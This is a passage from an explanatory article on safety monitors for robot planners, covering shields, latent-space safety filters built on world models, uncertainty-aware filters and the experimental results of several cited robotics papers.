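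The motion can also be jerky. If the planner always commands full acceleration and the monitor intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, the robot on the line brakes, accelerates when a new scan moves the frontier forward, and then has to brake again. This is safe, but unpleasant for a passenger and bad for fragile cargo.

One remedy is to look for the safe command closest to the planner's, as barrier filters do. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm. When the filter rejects a command, it samples several alternatives, some from a learned safety controller and some near the rejected command. It then picks the closest alternative that passes the check. This worked better overall than executing the first command from the safety controller.

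### Training with the monitor or adding it later

Interventions can also put a learned planner in situations its training data doesn't cover. A planner trained on human demonstrations has examples of people driving through doorways, but probably none of a robot that a monitor has stopped halfway through one at an odd angle. The planner's next proposal may be worse than its first and trigger another intervention.

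A monitor's own interventions can also make it less effective. In one of Tabbara and colleagues' tasks, the arm had to stack four blocks in a given order, and the filter had to prevent it from picking up the wrong one. Using camera images, the arm picked up only correct blocks in 64% of scenes, but it never completed the stack. The main causes were the limits of the task controller, collisions with blocks already stacked, and interventions that moved the arm partly out of the camera's view, which left the filter without the information it needed.

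Engineers can instead run the monitor while the planner is learning. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that early work on such monitors, called shields in reinforcement learning, required a shield to always be correct by its own definition of safety and to interfere as little as possible. A planner trained this way encounters the states that follow an intervention. If each intervention reduces its reward, it can also learn to avoid proposals that the monitor would reject.

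However, a planner trained with the monitor may come to rely on it. If training does not penalize interventions, a planner for the robot on the line could learn to accelerate toward every frontier, because the monitor always brakes in time. If the monitor then failed, this planner would be more dangerous than one trained without it. The planner would also adapt to that particular monitor and might need retraining after any change to it. Adding the monitor after training keeps the two modules independent, so engineers can replace either one.

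A third option is to run the monitor inside the planner's search, as in the diffusion planner for parking. Kim and colleagues argue that filtering only the final trajectory often restricts it too much, while a planner can keep improving candidates that are shielded during the search. This is plausible, but they did not test filtering only the final trajectory, so their results do not show how much the earlier filtering helped.

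### Hazards that are missing from the map

An occupancy map shows where a robot could hit something, but not that a cup is full, a stack of boxes is about to fall or a vase would break if bumped. Stopping, the usual backup, can also be unsafe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that sudden braking may spill a hot drink and that freezing mid-motion may make a robot lose its balance.

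The existing methods still work if engineers can describe the hazard with numbers. For example, if the robot on the line carries a drink that spills when the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s², it needs the weaker backup from the earlier examples. The monitor then has to intervene sooner, but the proof does not change.

For many household hazards, nobody can write down such a limit. Whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag bends, where the robot grips it and how the sweets slide. But people can easily recognise a spill in a photograph, and a network can learn to do the same.

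### Computing safety inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used this idea to build *latent safety filters*. These apply reachability analysis to a world model's compressed description of an image, called the *latent state* $z$. The method has four learned parts:

- An encoder turns camera images into the latent state.
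- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state $z'$ after an action $u$.
- A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, is negative if a failure has happened.
- A value network estimates whether the robot can still avoid a failure, and a safety controller picks the action with the highest value.

The classifier replaces the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value network learns to satisfy

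$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_u V(z')\Big\},$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. Without the discount, this would be the usual value function from reachability analysis. The discount makes the learning converge, but it also gives less weight to distant failures.

Suppose the classifier outputs 1 before a spill and −1 afterwards, and a spill has become unavoidable but is still $k$ steps away. The equation then gives

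$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value is negative only in the last 13 steps before the spill, or about 0.9 s at 15 steps per second. Before that, the state counts as safe even though the robot can no longer prevent the spill. A discount factor closer to 1 or a positive intervention threshold gives more warning. With a threshold of 0.3, which Nakamura and colleagues used on their real robot, the warning in this example comes 20 steps before the spill.

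The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid one round obstacle. The car started from 250 states from which an exact computation showed it could stay safe. The image-based filter kept it safe in 240 of these cases, and a learned controller with access to the car's exact state did so in 246. Using images therefore reduced safety only slightly here, but the filter's training data covered this simple world thoroughly.

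The hardware test used an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,300 recorded motions, most of them random and 150 of them demonstrations of spills. One planner had learned from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, which is unsafe when the bag is open. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The same filter hardly affected a well-trained planner, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also worked with a human operator, so a monitor added afterwards can work with very different planners.

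The filter still worked when the researchers changed the bag's colour or the tablecloth. But when they replayed an unsafe motion with bags of M&M's, which were stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the varieties. The encoder probably treated the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, while the dynamics network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### The premise that a learned monitor gives up

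A latent safety filter can still override any command, but it is no longer simple enough to verify. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can all be wrong. The argument for separation relied on a verifiable monitor as its second premise, so its conclusion no longer follows. The filter is a separate module trained only for safety, and it prevented many failures in the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

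Errors in the world model can be especially misleading because the safety controller learns entirely from predicted futures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car entering a dangerous region that is missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A filter trained on that prediction would treat the region as harmless.

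Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to measure how much they disagree. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure. The classifier's output $\ell$ becomes

$$\min\{\,\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The robot then avoids both known failures and situations its world model cannot predict, much as other monitors avoid unknown space.

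Conformal prediction sets the threshold. This guarantees a limit on how often the filter raises a false alarm by treating a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not on how many unfamiliar situations it misses.

The table compares this filter with the simpler latent filter on a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack. The planner had learned by reinforcement learning, and Seo and colleagues tested each version from 1,000 starting positions. The table also includes two tasks from Tabbara and colleagues, whose filter takes written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". They ran 50 scenes per task, and their completion figures include runs with collisions.

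| Task | Filter | Task completed | Failures | Commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block | none | 58% | 41% | 0% |
| | known failures only | 68% | 30% | 7% |
| | known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 38% |
| Moving a block | none | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| | written instructions | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| Wiping a table | none | 62% | 84% | 0% |
| | written instructions | 6% | 72% | 13% |

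Avoiding unfamiliar states halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but the filter overrode more than a third of the planner's commands. The filter with written instructions did much worse. In the wiping task, the robot cleaned almost nothing and still hit a forbidden object in most runs. Even when this filter received exact object positions instead of images, the collision rates in both tasks were close to 50%, so poor vision was not the only problem.

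The disagreement test also cannot reveal a hazard that the sensors never measure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded every time. A classifier using only ordinary images was 87% accurate at detecting overheating, but most of the images were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

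Someone also has to label the failures the classifier learns from. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do this automatically. They showed eleven models 250 images with failures and 250 without. The most accurate model overall recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures, and several others labelled almost every image as safe. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to classify many failures as safe.

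### Learned predictions with explicit checks

Some researchers try to correct the world model's errors while the robot is running. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to estimate a range of plausible states and acts on the lowest value within that range. This makes the filter more cautious when its predictions are poor, but it can respond to errors only after they appear.

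*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues for keeping the world model separate from what enforces the safety limits. The world model would supply predictions and their uncertainty, and a conventional safety filter would determine how they are used. JEPA-Shield comes close to this design. Its world model predicts the motion, and the shield checks that motion against explicit limits on position and trailer angle, with stopping as its backup.

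This restores part of the second premise. Engineers can verify the checks and the backup, and they can measure errors in predicted motion, which is easier than judging whether a latent value is correct. But the shield still relies on a network to mark the obstacles, and Kim and colleagues calibrate only the motion predictions. If the network misses a parked car, the shield may approve a plan that drives into it. On an exploring robot, the shield would also need to treat everything outside the camera's view as occupied. This was unnecessary in the parking tests because they used an overhead camera.
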